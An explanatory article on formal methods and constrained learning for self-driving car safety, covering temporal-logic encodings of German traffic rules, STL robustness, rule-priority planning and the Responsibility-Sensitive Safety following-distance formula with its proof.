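# Formal methods and constrained learning as safety guarantees for autonomous vehicles

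## What a safety guarantee for a self-driving car claims

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Before it shares the road with people, its makers have to give some reason to believe that it will not drive dangerously. That reason can come from test driving or from mathematical proof. Formal methods and constrained learning both aim at proof. Formal methods come from computer science, where engineers first used them to check digital circuits and programs. They include exact languages for writing down a requirement and procedures for proving that a system meets it. Constrained learning comes from machine learning. A driving program improves by trial and error while the training procedure tries to keep some measure of danger below a limit. Both approaches aim to provide a safety guarantee, which is a statement about the car's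 behaviour together with an argument that the statement follows from listed conditions.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Planning selects a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or overtaking a particular car. Acting converts that choice into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) uses a finer division (localisation, perception, motion planning, decision-making and control) and reports that most of the industry builds cars from separate modules of this kind. In an end-to-end design, one learned component does nearly everything. Nvidia's PilotNet, for example, is a neural network that maps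 the pixels of a single front-facing camera to steering commands. The choice of design affects what anyone can prove. Engineers can state a requirement for a modular car in terms of the list of objects, positions and speeds it produces internally, but PilotNet produces no such list between the pixels and the steering command.

A car can crash because a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who wrote for the driving-technology company Mobileye, call protection against such faults functional safety, and the car industry has a standard for it, ISO 26262. A car without any of these faults can still make an unsafe decision, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Their own subject is nominal safety, which is whether the car's decisions are safe when all the hardware and software works as designed.

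### State, policy and specification

Researchers call the automated vehicle under study the ego vehicle. Its state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: where the ego vehicle is, which way it points, how fast it moves, and the same for everyone nearby. A trajectory is the sequence of states over time. A policy is the rule that maps what the vehicle knows to what it does next. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the link between these as

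$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ is the command that the policy outputs, and $w_k$ is a disturbance outside the policy's control. The function $f_k$ is the model of how the vehicle and its surroundings move. In traffic the model also has to account for what other drivers choose to do, which is much harder to bound than a gust of wind.

A specification is a precise statement of what the vehicle must always, or never, do. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* that "safety" has a technical meaning that can mislead newcomers. In formal methods, a safety specification is any statement that some undesired outcome never happens. "Stay in lane at all times" is therefore a safety specification, even though a car about to turn left may properly leave its lane. A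 liveness specification instead requires something good to happen eventually, such as arrival at the destination.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. One system's domain might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. A safety proof has to cover only the conditions in the domain, so a proof for this system can use braking figures for dry asphalt, but it would not be valid for a system that also drives in snow.

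### The if-then form

Every guarantee of this kind claims that if the assumptions hold and the vehicle follows the policy, then the specification holds. An assumption is a condition on the road, the vehicle or other road users that the proof takes as true. In the simplest theorem of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, the specification is that the ego vehicle never hits the car in front from behind. The policy is to brake in a set way whenever the gap falls below a distance calculated from a formula. The assumptions are that the car in front never brakes harder than a stated limit and never drives backwards.

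If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed limit, the theorem does not guarantee that the ego vehicle will stop in time, though the vehicle may still do so. Brunke and colleagues note that, in general, guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure already in the mathematical problem.

A safety proof can depend on an assumption that looks harmless. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of proofs for automatic car-following in which the leading car never changes lane. Without that condition, the leading car may swerve out of the lane and reveal a stationary vehicle too close for the ego vehicle to avoid. They also observe that some papers deal with uncertainty about the future movements of other road users, some with the error between the planned path and the path the car actually drives, and some with road users hidden from view. A proof that handles only one of these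 uncertainties in effect assumes the others are absent, whether or not the paper lists those assumptions.

### Every case, a stated probability, or an average

Guarantees also differ in how much they cover. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. Let $c_k$ be a quantity that is zero or negative when the car is safe at step $k$, for example the minimum permitted gap minus the actual gap. A hard, or worst-case, guarantee is

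$$c_k \le 0 \quad \text{at every step, for every disturbance the assumptions allow.}$$

A probabilistic guarantee is $\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$, with $p$ a number such as 0.999. At the weakest level, designers only discourage violations with a penalty, or they limit an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_k$ is now usually a cost that is never negative, such as one unit for each second the car spends too close to another, and $d$ is a budget for the whole trip.

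Two policies can have the same average violation time but very different shares of trips without a violation. Suppose each policy drives 1,000 trips. The first drives too close for exactly one second on every trip. The second drives 999 trips without fault and spends 1,000 seconds too close on the remaining one. Both average one second per trip, so both meet a budget of $d = 1$, but the share of trips without any violation is zero for the first policy and 99.9% for the second. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a limit on expected cumulative cost and a limit on the probability of a violation are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost makes the first imply the second. In the example, every trip with a violation includes at least one second too close, so a budget of $d = 0.001$ ensures that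 at most one trip in 1,000 contains a violation. But that budget also rules out the second policy, which already meets that target.

It also matters what period a probability refers to. The formula from Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step separately, whereas Mestres and colleagues require the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a car updates ten times a second, is safe at each update with probability 0.999, and failures at different updates are independent, its chance of getting through a minute without a failure is $0.999^{600}$, or about 55%.

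The levels also require different things from the engineer. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main advantage of soft constraints (penalties and averages) is that they need no explicit model of the vehicle or its surroundings, since the program learns about danger from experience. Probabilistic methods need a probabilistic model, or enough data to build one. Hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists collisions in autonomous driving among these cases. Hard constraints require an accurate model and make the vehicle somewhat more cautious than necessary. The review recommends combining the two, with soft constraints during training and a hard check on each command once the vehicle is in use.

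A worst-case proof covers only the worst case its assumptions allow. If cars ahead stay within the assumed braking limit on 99.9% of occasions, the proof supports the claim that the self-driving car is safe on at least 99.9% of occasions. A stronger claim would require finding out what happens in the other 0.1%.

### Why absolute safety is out of reach

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They show that a driver surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee this, because a neighbouring car could steer into theirs and they would have nowhere to escape. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a related idea, the inevitable collision state, from which a crash follows whatever the ego vehicle does. The surrounded car is not yet in such a state, but any of its neighbours could put it in one within a second. A rule against ever being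 surrounded "amounts to staying in the parking lot", in the words of the RSS paper, because any motorway with more than two lanes produces the situation.

RSS therefore aims for a weaker property, that the ego vehicle never causes a collision. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Under this duty, a person must take reasonable care when doing things that could hurt others. A careful driver prepares for what other people might reasonably do, not for everything they could physically do. RSS defines "reasonably" with numerical limits, and if every road user kept to those limits and responded as the rules require, no collisions would occur.

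One objection to this shift from "no collisions" to "no collisions of its own making" is that a car could be blameless and still dangerous, for example by letting a crash happen that it could easily have avoided. RSS partly addresses this with a rule that a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. The objection still partly holds, because a guarantee about causes does not establish how many collisions the car will be in.

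Regulators have not asked for absolute safety either. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. One of the two legal texts is still pending. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object, and the text fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The comparison with a competent human differs from the test in RSS, because good drivers also avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault.

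### Soundness and permissiveness

A policy that keeps the car parked with the brake on meets the specification "never drive into another road user", and the proof takes one line. Even this policy is not absolutely safe, because another driver may reverse into the car. It is harder to prove that a car meets the specification when it also has to reach a destination.

A safety guarantee is sound to the extent that its assumptions cover what really happens on the road. Its permissiveness is how much useful driving it still allows. For example, a guarantee that keeps the car parked is very sound but has no permissiveness.

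Soundness and usefulness usually conflict for a moving car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the conflict to individual parameters in the model. If the model assumes a higher braking limit for the car in front, real cars will exceed that limit less often, so soundness improves, but the ego vehicle must follow at a greater distance. With no limit at all, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic could not flow. They find the same problem in a rule that a lane change must never make anyone else adjust their speed. In dense traffic, a car following that rule might never find a big enough gap, and it would hold up everyone behind it while it waited.

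A liveness specification, such as reaching the destination within ten minutes, would rule out a car that stays parked. But whether the car can satisfy it depends on traffic jams and on other people giving way, and assumptions about these are hard to justify. Mehdipour and colleagues note that verification still concentrates on safety specifications and that methods for more complicated rules are at an early stage. The proof therefore tends not to cover permissiveness, and readers have to ask about it separately.

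### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

Researchers often explain the limits of these guarantees by saying that driving is high-dimensional, meaning it involves many variables. They use that term for three different difficulties.

One difficulty is that the number of state variables grows with the number of road users. At a junction with ten road users besides the ego vehicle, each vehicle or other road user needs at least four variables, two for position, one for heading and one for speed. That makes 11 × 4 = 44 variables in total. A method that cut each variable into just ten intervals and checked every combination would face $10^{44}$ cases. If each of the ten other road users may turn left, turn right or go straight on, there are also $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations of routes, even ignoring timing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety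 Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the complexity of autonomous systems often makes formal verification infeasible, and that engineers then use simulations that treat the system as a black box.

Parameters are numbers, such as tyre grip, load and response time, that stay roughly fixed during one encounter but vary between roads, days and vehicles. The RSS rule for following another car has four, and their values can differ between human and robotic drivers and between road surfaces. Covering both kinds of driver on dry, wet, icy and snowy roads already takes 32 values for this one rule. The algebra of the proof is the same whatever the values are, but it becomes harder to know that all 32 are right.

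Sensor inputs are by far the most numerous. A single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values. A more basic obstacle than their number is that nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixel values, exactly which images show a pedestrian. Many guarantees avoid this problem by leaving out the step of interpreting images. Brunke and colleagues, for instance, assume direct, though noisy, measurements of the state. When a sensing system cannot distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, a formal method has to consider both possibilities, which enlarges the set of states to check.

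Work on a guarantee follows a rough order. Engineers write the traffic rules as formal requirements, prove that a driving rule, such as keeping a safe following distance, meets them, and choose values for the quantities in the proof. They then build software that runs while the car drives, computing where other road users could be and correcting unsafe commands. If the driving policy is learned, they add safety constraints to its training. After that, they try to extend the argument to perception and neural networks, and test the assumptions against real traffic.

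## Writing traffic rules as formal requirements

Section 4 of the German road traffic code (StVO) normally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. People follow this rule without assigning a number to the distance. To prove that an automated vehicle follows it, someone must first define which vehicle counts as the one in front, how far is far enough, and which exceptions "normally" allows. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that lawmakers leave such questions open because courts must be able to judge cases even when evidence is lacking.

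### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues translate the rules for German motorways into formulas in four steps. For each rule, they first collect the relevant parts of the national code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then rewrite the rule in precise, ordinary language, including the situation in which it applies, so that lawyers can check it before it becomes a formula. Next, they define predicates, which are statements about the traffic scene that are true or false at each moment. Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula.

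Even a simple predicate, such as whether two vehicles are in the same lane, involves choices. Maierhofer and colleagues divide the road into short segments, chain these into lanes, and count two vehicles as in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common. A car straddling a lane marking is therefore in both lanes and must keep its distance from the vehicles ahead in each.

Formal traffic rules need numbers in place of vague terms, and the law provides only some of them. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalized the German rules for dual carriageways. These rules allow a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and the researchers used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They found no legal value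 that an automated vehicle could use for "dense traffic", which suspends several rules, so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 m.

The code does not define overtaking either. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) defines it as changing lane, passing and moving back. German courts have held that passing is enough, and Esterle and colleagues adopted the courts' definition. Under that definition, a car that stays in the right-hand lane and moves ahead of a slower car on its left has overtaken on the right, which is normally illegal.

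Exceptions come next. Esterle and colleagues write every rule in the form "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", and add each exception to the premise with a "not" in front of it. The ban on passing on the right then applies if the car is

- not in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway,
- not in an acceleration lane,
- not in dense traffic, and
- either outside a built-up area or on a motorway.

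The last condition needs brackets around it because logicians conventionally evaluate "and" before "or". Without the brackets, the ban would apply on every motorway, even in a traffic jam.

A formula can also be weaker than the law. German law requires drivers to move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. Esterle and colleagues relaxed this to a ban on changing lanes before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind, so a car that stayed in the left-hand lane for the rest of its journey would satisfy their formula.

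### Three temporal logics

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from now on, $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ that it holds at some moment, and $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ becomes true. Mehdipour and colleagues give this example:

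$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pedestrian on road} \Rightarrow (\text{slow down}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{pedestrian on pavement})\big).$$

A traffic rule might require a car to slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road, until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. In temporal logic, the standard "until" also requires the pedestrian to get there eventually. If the pedestrian never leaves the road, the car breaks the rule however it drives. To avoid this, an engineer has to use a weaker version of "until" without that requirement.

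LTL deals with the order of events but not with how long they take. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time limits to the operators, so that $\text{slow down}\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,5]}\ \text{stopped}$ means that the car slows down and comes to a halt within five seconds. MTL can also refer to the past, which Maierhofer and colleagues need for the following-distance rule. If another driver cuts in, the gap may suddenly be too short through no fault of the ego vehicle. Their formula is, in slightly shortened form,

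$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{other car in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\,\text{cut-in begins} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{safe distance}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at some moment in the last $t_c$ seconds". The ego vehicle has $t_c$ seconds to restore the gap. During that time it obeys the rule even though it may be too close to stop, so a proof that it always obeys the rule is not yet a proof that it can always stop.

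Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities such as speed and distance. A speed limit becomes $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(v(t) < v_{\max})$, where $v(t)$ is the car's speed at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the drive examined. Mehdipour and colleagues found in their survey that researchers prefer STL for traffic rules, largely because it measures how well a car meets a rule as well as whether it does.

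*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) presents another logic for driving, which places vehicles on a grid and has operators for the cells in front, behind, left and right. A formula can name a cell and refer back to it later, for example to state that a vehicle is still where it was one step ago. The researchers propose their checking algorithms for offline work such as generating test cases.

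### Robustness as a margin

The measure that STL provides is called robustness. It is positive if the car meets the rule with something to spare, and negative if the car breaks the rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard definition, which builds the robustness $\rho$ of a long formula from its parts. If a predicate has the form $p \ge 0$, its robustness is the value of $p$. The other cases are

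$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi) &= -\rho(\varphi), \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big), &\qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big), \\
\rho(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi) &= \min_k\, \rho(\varphi, k), &\qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}\,\varphi) &= \max_k\, \rho(\varphi, k),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $k$ runs over the time steps. "Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment is enough to break the rule.

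Take the rule that the gap to the car in front must always be at least the required gap, which changes with the speeds of the two cars. Suppose a car records these values at three successive moments:

| Moment | Actual gap | Required gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 25 m | 5 m |
| 2 | 28 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 26 m | 27 m | −1 m |

The smallest margin is −1 m, so the robustness is −1 m, which means the car has broken the rule by one metre. A yes-or-no check would show only that the car broke the rule. Planning software can use the robustness value to compare possible manoeuvres and look for one with a larger margin.

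The minimum also ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that is one metre too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that is a metre too close for a minute. Halder and colleagues give the example of a planner choosing between two paths around a broken-down vehicle. Both leave the lane by the same distance, but only one returns to it. Their robustness for the lane-keeping rule is identical, so the score does not favour the path that returns. Measuring only the duration of a violation did not solve the problem. In a simulated junction, a planner using such a measure drove off the road to make way for an ambulance and did not come back.

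Averaging over time helps with simple rules but distorts combined ones. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car breaks one rule by 100 and meets another with a margin of 0.1, and an averaging measure gives about −50 for the pair. They therefore keep the minimum and maximum for combining rules and change only the score of each predicate, so that it reflects both the size of a violation and how long it will last. Engineers still have to decide how to weigh size against duration.

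### What recorded traffic shows

Checking a formula against recorded driving can reveal mistakes in the formula as well as in the driving. Esterle and colleagues replayed one merging scene from Germany and one from China, both taken from the INTERACTION dataset of dense traffic recordings. They converted each LTL formula into a small state machine and used it to monitor every vehicle. They note that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean an error in the formula. The replays did lead them to correct several predicates.

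Their final formulas gave these approximate violation rates:

| Rule | German scene | Chinese scene |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance to the car in front (share of time) | 8% | 4% |
| Safe distance to the car behind when changing lane (share of lane changes) | 25% | 25% |
| Merging in turn where a lane ends (share of vehicles) | 1% | over 2% |

These rates depend on the numbers in the predicates. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance violations than an earlier study, and they attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time they included in the required gap. They also applied German rules to Chinese drivers, and adjusted the predicates on the same recordings they then used to judge those drivers. The rates are therefore better evidence of how far ordinary driving departs from these formulas than of how often people break the law. Even so, a proof that relied on other drivers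 always leaving a safe gap when changing lanes would have rested on a false assumption in about a quarter of the lane changes in these scenes.

Maierhofer and colleagues present nine motorway rules in detail and evaluate their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The rules cover following distance, speed limits, stopping, reversing, impeding the flow of traffic, and making room for vehicles that join from a slip road. Another rule requires drivers in a jam to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, with those in the leftmost lane keeping to its left edge and everyone else keeping to the right. There is also a rule against unnecessary braking. They list the acceptable cases, such as braking when the gap to the vehicle ahead is already too short, and count all other braking as unnecessary, so a car that brakes hard for a good reason missing from the list breaks the rule.

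Junctions need more rules, and mistakes there are common. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, cite German statistics for 2019 in which errors over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, compared with 16.1% for following too closely. They turn the hierarchy of road signs into numbers, and the car with the higher number goes first. A car going straight ahead on a priority road has priority 5, a car at a give-way sign 2, and a car at a stop sign 1. They evaluate the formulas on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. To keep the task manageable, they assume a clear view of the junction and leave out cyclists, buses, trains, police officers' signals and pedestrians, so complying with every formula would not show how a car treats people crossing on foot.

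Rizaldi and colleagues wanted to be certain that the software checking compliance with traffic rules was correct. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. They first wrote the traffic rules with abstract terms such as "safe distance". They then defined each term using positions, speeds and accelerations, proved the definitions correct, and had Isabelle generate the monitoring code. This removes a class of programming errors. But the proof only relates the code to a mathematical description of the rule, and Isabelle cannot establish whether a court would accept that description.

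### When rules conflict

Suppose a van is parked in the car's lane, and the lane's left edge is marked by a solid line that drivers must not cross. The car cannot pass the van without leaving its lane. If its software is designed never to break a rule, the car waits until the van leaves.

Some conflicts between rules are already in the law. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other because the code does not make merging in turn an exception to the right of way, and they call for a clarification. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes searching for such contradictions systematically. The method translates rules from the UK Highway Code into timed automata,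 which are state machines with clocks, and runs them side by side to identify rules that may conflict.

Engineers could write an exception in advance for every conflict that depends on the situation, but Halder and colleagues consider this cumbersome and often unworkable because there are too many combinations. A common alternative is to give each violation a penalty and minimise the total. If crossing the line by a metre carries the same penalty as ten seconds of delay, the car crosses whenever it would otherwise wait longer than that. The same penalty might be sensible next to an empty bus lane but reckless next to oncoming traffic.

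A priority ordering avoids trading one rule against another. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes rulebooks, in which engineers rank the rules by importance and the car may break a lower rule to satisfy a higher one. Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked against each other, so the planner may have no basis for choosing between several options. A complete ranking removes this gap and allows lexicographic comparison, in which the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie.

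Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that comes first in this order. Halder and colleagues illustrate it with a broken-down vehicle and three rules: avoid collisions, then make progress, then stay in lane. They sort violations of each rule into numbered bands, with 0 for full compliance, and combine the bands into one score:

$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}.$$

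| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The multipliers prevent lower rules from outweighing a higher one. The progress band goes up to 6 and the lane band up to 3, so after multiplication they add at most 27 points in total, less than the 32 for a collision.

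The bands also stop tiny differences on a higher rule from deciding which path wins. With exact values, a path that is better by 0.001 on a higher rule would win however badly it did on the lower rules. The disadvantage is that two violations of different sizes can fall into the same band, and the planner then chooses between the paths using a lower rule. Full compliance has its own band, so the planner never treats a small violation as full compliance.

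To find a low-scoring path, the planner generates about a thousand random sequences of steering and acceleration commands, then simulates and scores each one. It shifts its search towards the better sequences and repeats this over 20 rounds, with less variation and fewer samples each time. Halder and colleagues tested it with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

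Halder and colleagues have tested the planner only in simulation. In their junction scenario, the car made a new plan for every 0.2-second step, but computing each plan took an average of 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor, which is too slow for real-time use. The planner assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and with a limited number of samples it may miss the best path. Because the planner breaks rules by design, they recommend that a human operator or an automatic check approve each plan, with an emergency manoeuvre ready if approval fails.

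The outcome also depends heavily on the ranking. In the three-rule example, making progress ranks above staying in lane, so the car drives around the obstacle. In the list of 12 rules, staying in lane is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last. The rule about maintaining the flow of traffic does not apply behind a slow vehicle, so a car that followed this list strictly would wait behind the broken-down vehicle. Neither ranking comes from a traffic code, and Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such prioritised rules.

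### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand takes expertise in both law and logic, and every country needs its own set, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Manas and colleagues describe an approach by McLachlan and others that rewrites legal text in structured English, then in simple logic, and draws the result as a map that lawyers can read. More recent systems use large language models. TR2MTL uses one to translate traffic rules from ordinary language into MTL. Manas and colleagues also describe an experimental design by Cai and others that works while the car drives. One component looks up the law that applies, such as the duty to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and a language model interprets it for the planner.

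An accuracy figure for such a system can measure several things. The easiest test is whether the output is a grammatical formula, but a grammatical formula may still leave out an exception. Accuracy on individual conditions can be much higher than accuracy on whole formulas. The formula that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote for driving faster than traffic on the left contains 13 predicates, counting repeats. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the whole formula correctly only about 51% of the time.

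Comparing the model's formula with an expert's is a stricter test, but experts disagree. A model that defined overtaking as Rizaldi and colleagues did would fail a test based on Esterle and colleagues' definition, and vice versa. Running both formulas on the same recorded traffic and examining every case where their results differ would be more informative, though a person would still have to decide which result was right. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand STL formulas, so a reviewer who only reads the model's formula may miss a mistake. A plain-language version, like the one Maierhofer and colleagues prepare for lawyers, would also help reviewers.

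### Rules that resist a formula

Some legal terms are vague because they leave a judgement to be made later. German law forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that other traffic has to slow down. A judge can decide whether a reason was good after hearing what happened, but a formula has to specify the good reasons in advance, and nobody can list them all. "Reasonable care" has the same problem on a larger scale, since it applies to everything a driver does.

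The rule for an officer's hand signal is short: if an officer signals the car to stop, it must stop. But evaluating that condition depends on recognising the officer, the gesture and the driver it is meant for. The signal also overrides lights and signs, so it adds an exception to nearly every other rule at the junction. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff left these signals out, which keeps the formulas short but excludes many accident scenes, where robotaxis have had trouble in practice.

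Local custom may not appear in any legal text. Drivers in the Chinese recordings overtook with less than the required speed advantage much more often than drivers in the German ones. Esterle and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was different laws, a different idea of what counts as "substantially faster", or different traffic.

Defenders of formalisation answer some of these objections. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that rules are usually vague because evidence is missing, and that this reason is weaker for automated vehicles, which record the surrounding traffic and can be held to exact limits. They also argue that strict compliance need not disturb other traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people. The researchers define each predicate separately, so engineers can replace one when a court rules differently or the car crosses a border.

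The argument from better evidence works well for distances and speeds. A recording can show that a gap was 26 m, which may be all a court needs to know. Recordings don't help much with "good reason", because two people can watch the same one and still disagree about whether the driver should have braked. Manas and colleagues recommend robustness for terms such as "sufficient" distance because it measures how far a car is from the threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

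Developers who program a car without formulas still make these choices, because its software will brake at one distance and not at another. That threshold will be somewhere in the code or in a neural network's weights. A written formula at least gives lawyers and regulators a definite number to dispute.

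## Proving a safe distance between vehicles

A temporal-logic formula can require a safe distance to the car in front, but someone still has to work out how many metres that is. RSS provides a formula for the distance and a proof that the distance is long enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built RSS on five rules of careful driving:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
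3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give, never as something to take.
4. Take extra care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how to express such rules mathematically. For each driving situation, engineers write a condition and a response. The condition may refer only to present quantities, such as positions and speeds, so that software can check it immediately. The response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition is true. Software can therefore check whether the current gap is big enough instead of predicting whether the cars will collide.

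### Calculating the following distance

When two cars are on a single-lane road and neither ever reverses, the gap between them is safe under RSS if the follower would avoid a collision even in a specific worst case. In that case, the leader brakes at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the hardest braking assumed in the model. The follower may accelerate at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, the gentlest braking that the response allows, until it stops.

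A car that slows from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$ takes $v/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/2a$. Let $v_r$ be the follower's speed, $v_f$ the leader's, and $u = v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$ the highest speed the follower can reach by the end of its response time. The required gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \ \rho\,\frac{v_r + u}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right).$$

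The first term is the distance the follower covers while it is still reacting, at an average speed halfway between $v_r$ and $u$. The next term is its braking distance from speed $u$. The formula subtracts the leader's braking distance because the leader keeps moving while it brakes. Taking the maximum with zero replaces a negative result with zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 0.3 g, and then brakes at 0.6 g. The leader brakes at 1 g, where g is 9.81 m/s².

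| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travel at 25 m/s during the response time | 12.5 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 m |
| Follower's braking distance from 26.5 m/s | 59.5 m |
| Leader's braking distance | −31.9 m |
| **Required gap** | **40.5 m** |

Much of this gap is needed because the follower may brake less hard than the leader. If the follower could always brake at 1 g too, 16.7 m would be enough.

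Unlike the RSS formula, the emergency braking systems in many ordinary cars use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. A system that reacts two seconds before impact would do nothing until the gap had shrunk to 2 cm. With the parameter values above, RSS would require about 11.5 m, because the formula accounts for the possibility that the leader suddenly brakes.

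### Why the car never hits the one in front

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than the required distance, even if nobody is about to crash. The follower must then make the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

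The proof first shows that the formula gives a long enough gap for one braking manoeuvre. The follower brakes less hard than the leader, so once it is moving faster than the leader, it stays faster until the leader has stopped. The gap therefore can't grow again once it starts to shrink, so it is smallest either at the start of the manoeuvre or when both cars have stopped. The cars are apart at the start, and the formula ensures that they are still apart at the end, so they never touch.

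An argument by induction extends this to the whole trip. The follower begins parked and sets off only when the gap is safe. Suppose that at some later moment the gap is safe and no collision has happened. If the gap stays safe from then on, the cars never collide, because they would have to come too close first. Otherwise, the gap eventually drops to the required distance and the proper response begins. The calculation for a single manoeuvre shows that the follower then either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. If it stops, it waits for a safe gap before moving again. In either case, the gap is safe again and no collision has happened, so the same reasoning applies to the next stretch of the trip.

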